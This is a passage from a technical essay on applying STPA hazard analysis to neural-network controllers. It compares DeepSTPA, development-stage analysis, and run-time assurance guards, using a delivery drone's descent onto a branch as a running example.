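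DeepSTPA also divides the network, but into layers rather than beliefs and decisions. In one example, a layer scans its input through a window that is too large or moves too far at each step, so the layer passes on too little information. In another, the network's estimate of an action's future reward differs from the true value. The brake selects the action with the highest estimate, so this error can make it choose the wrong one.

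Looking at layers can help an engineer find a technical fault, but it doesn't restore STAMP's distinction. A wrong estimate of future reward could come from the network's prediction of what will happen or from how much reward that outcome receives. Developers choose the window size before training and it stays the same, so it isn't something a layer does. It would be clearer to record the choice as an unsafe action by the developers.

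To address the wrong estimates, Qi and colleagues call for more varied training data, a balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, the reuse of past experience in training, and additional rewards to guide the network. These requirements could apply to almost any network trained by reinforcement learning. A more useful requirement for a brake would specify which situations the training has to include.

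Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA analysis of an emergency brake. By their own ratings, DeepSTPA identifies hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA only "partially", but DeepSTPA takes more time and effort. A diagram with more control actions would be expected to lead to more unsafe ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the additional unsafe actions cause accidents or whether the requirements prevent any.

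Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, also extend STPA to development, but they don't divide the network into a control algorithm and a process model. They analysed a program that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies, a network that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and systems that generate images from text. For the image systems, the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15, including developers and artists. For the insulin network, she met two researchers every month for eight months.

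The developers Rismani and colleagues consulted had little insight into or control over what their models had learned internally. The researchers therefore limited their analysis to activities that people do control, such as collecting data, choosing a model and publishing its output. This suits hazard analysis well, because a requirement is useful only if somebody can carry it out.

They also found that the same component can be a controller in one setting and part of the controlled process in another. The infection warning is only advice if doctors may ignore it, but when a hospital requires them to act on it, the program in effect controls what they do. This explains the ambiguity in Barrett and colleagues' classification of wrong goals, since an AI that someone supervises may also control something else.

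Rismani and colleagues found several types of causes that an analysis of the finished network would miss. Teams often build a model with data that another team collected earlier, and have no way to report problems back. Developers may receive incomplete safety requirements or lack the time to meet them. A doctor who doesn't know why the program raised an alarm has a flawed process model and may order the wrong test.

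They describe another kind of cause as unique to AI. A system's capabilities can change through retraining, updates or wider use faster than people adapt the safeguards. This problem is common with networks, but it isn't as new as they suggest, since the Handbook already includes control algorithms that become inadequate over time.

Their method doesn't identify what is wrong inside a network either. It has one category for components that function erroneously, which covers both pumps and models. An insulin network would belong there whether it estimated a patient's blood sugar incorrectly or estimated it correctly but dosed for the wrong target level.

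For the drone, the development analysis would look for decisions that could cause or hide the dangerous descent. Perhaps every landing site in the simulator was clear, or the penalty for touching something was too low. Perhaps the company trained the drone for car parks and then started using it in gardens without telling the developers. The requirements would be to include blocked landing sites in training and pre-release tests, and to repeat the tests before using the drone in a new kind of place.

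### Which requirements depend on the split

The four approaches lead to different requirements for the same descent.

| Approach | Possible cause | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, network as controller | The network believes that the site is clear | Train it to recognise branches |
| Two parts, network as controller | The network registers the branch but gives contact too little weight | Increase the penalty for contact |
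| Two parts, supervisor as controller | The supervisor believes that the network avoids branches | Show her the clearance and tell her when to abort |
| Input and output, class 1 | The network descends although the lidar shows the branch | Block the descent if the lidar shows an object too close |
| Input and output, class 2 | The lidar misses the branch | Add a different kind of sensor |
| Mission phases | Landings fail in strong wind or near dense trees | Land only in conditions that the drone has passed in tests |
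| Development | Every landing site in the simulator was clear | Include blocked sites in training and release tests |

Only the first two rows require anyone to know which part of the network's decision is at fault. For the second sensor, the analyst needs to know what the lidar showed, but not how the network interpreted it. Training with blocked landing sites could help with either flaw, as moving the coins did in CoinRun, provided the penalty for contact is high enough to affect what the network learns.

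Engineers could make the changes in both of the first two rows, as Senczyszyn and colleagues did for wind, but this can overcorrect. Better data alone would give braking controller A the correct threshold of 0.1. If the engineers also made collisions count ten times as much, the threshold would fall to 0.01, and the car would brake even when its readings strongly indicated a clear road. A drone with the same two changes might avoid landing on long grass.

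Tests on clear landing sites would reveal this, and the engineers could then reduce the penalty. They can therefore find a good combination by trial and error, without diagnosing which part is at fault. A diagnosis would reduce the number of attempts, which matters most when training is expensive or the tests cover only some of the situations the drone will meet.

### A guard outside the network

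The requirement to block the descent is an example of run-time assurance. A separate program checks the network's commands during flight and replaces a dangerous one with a safe alternative, such as hovering. This check doesn't depend on why the network gave the command.

Suppose the drone descends at speed $v$, the guard needs time $t$ to react, and the motors can slow the drone at a rate $a$. To stop at a distance $s$ from the branch, the guard has to intervene when the branch is this far below:

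$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + s$$

At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and a separation of 0.25 metres, this distance is 0.95 metres. The guard lets the network continue the descent until it reaches that distance, then stops the descent if the lidar still shows a branch.

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues applied STPA to a system of this kind. A neural network flies an uncrewed aircraft in formation with a crewed one, while a run-time assurance system guards against collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. The emergency braking that Uber switched off in its test car could have served a similar purpose, because it didn't depend on how Uber's software had labelled the woman.

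The guard is itself a controller, and engineers write it in the ordinary way. Its control algorithm is the rule for intervening, and its process model includes the lidar reading and the value of $a$. If a heavy package halves the deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the guard still intervenes at 0.95 metres, and the drone hits the branch at about 1 metre per second. Engineers can correct this flaw in the guard's dynamics model by changing $a$. Run-time assurance therefore moves the safety requirement to a component where an analyst can easily apply STAMP's distinction, so the system as a whole still needs it.

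A guard helps with class 1 scenarios, but not with class 2 if it uses the same lidar as the network. If the lidar misses the branch, the guard will miss it too. Senczyszyn and colleagues also point out that such safeguards work well for known hazards but poorly for behaviour that their designers didn't foresee. For example, a guard that only measures the distance below the drone won't stop the network from flying the drone sideways into a wall.

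The guard can also introduce hazards. If it keeps the drone hovering over long grass until the battery runs out, the drone will fall. The engineers could add rules to the guard, such as one to choose another landing site when the battery is low, but each new rule gives the guard more of the task they trained the network to do. If the guard has to intervene on many landings, they'll probably need to improve the network too, and then it matters again whether the network overlooks branches or accepts the risk of hitting them.
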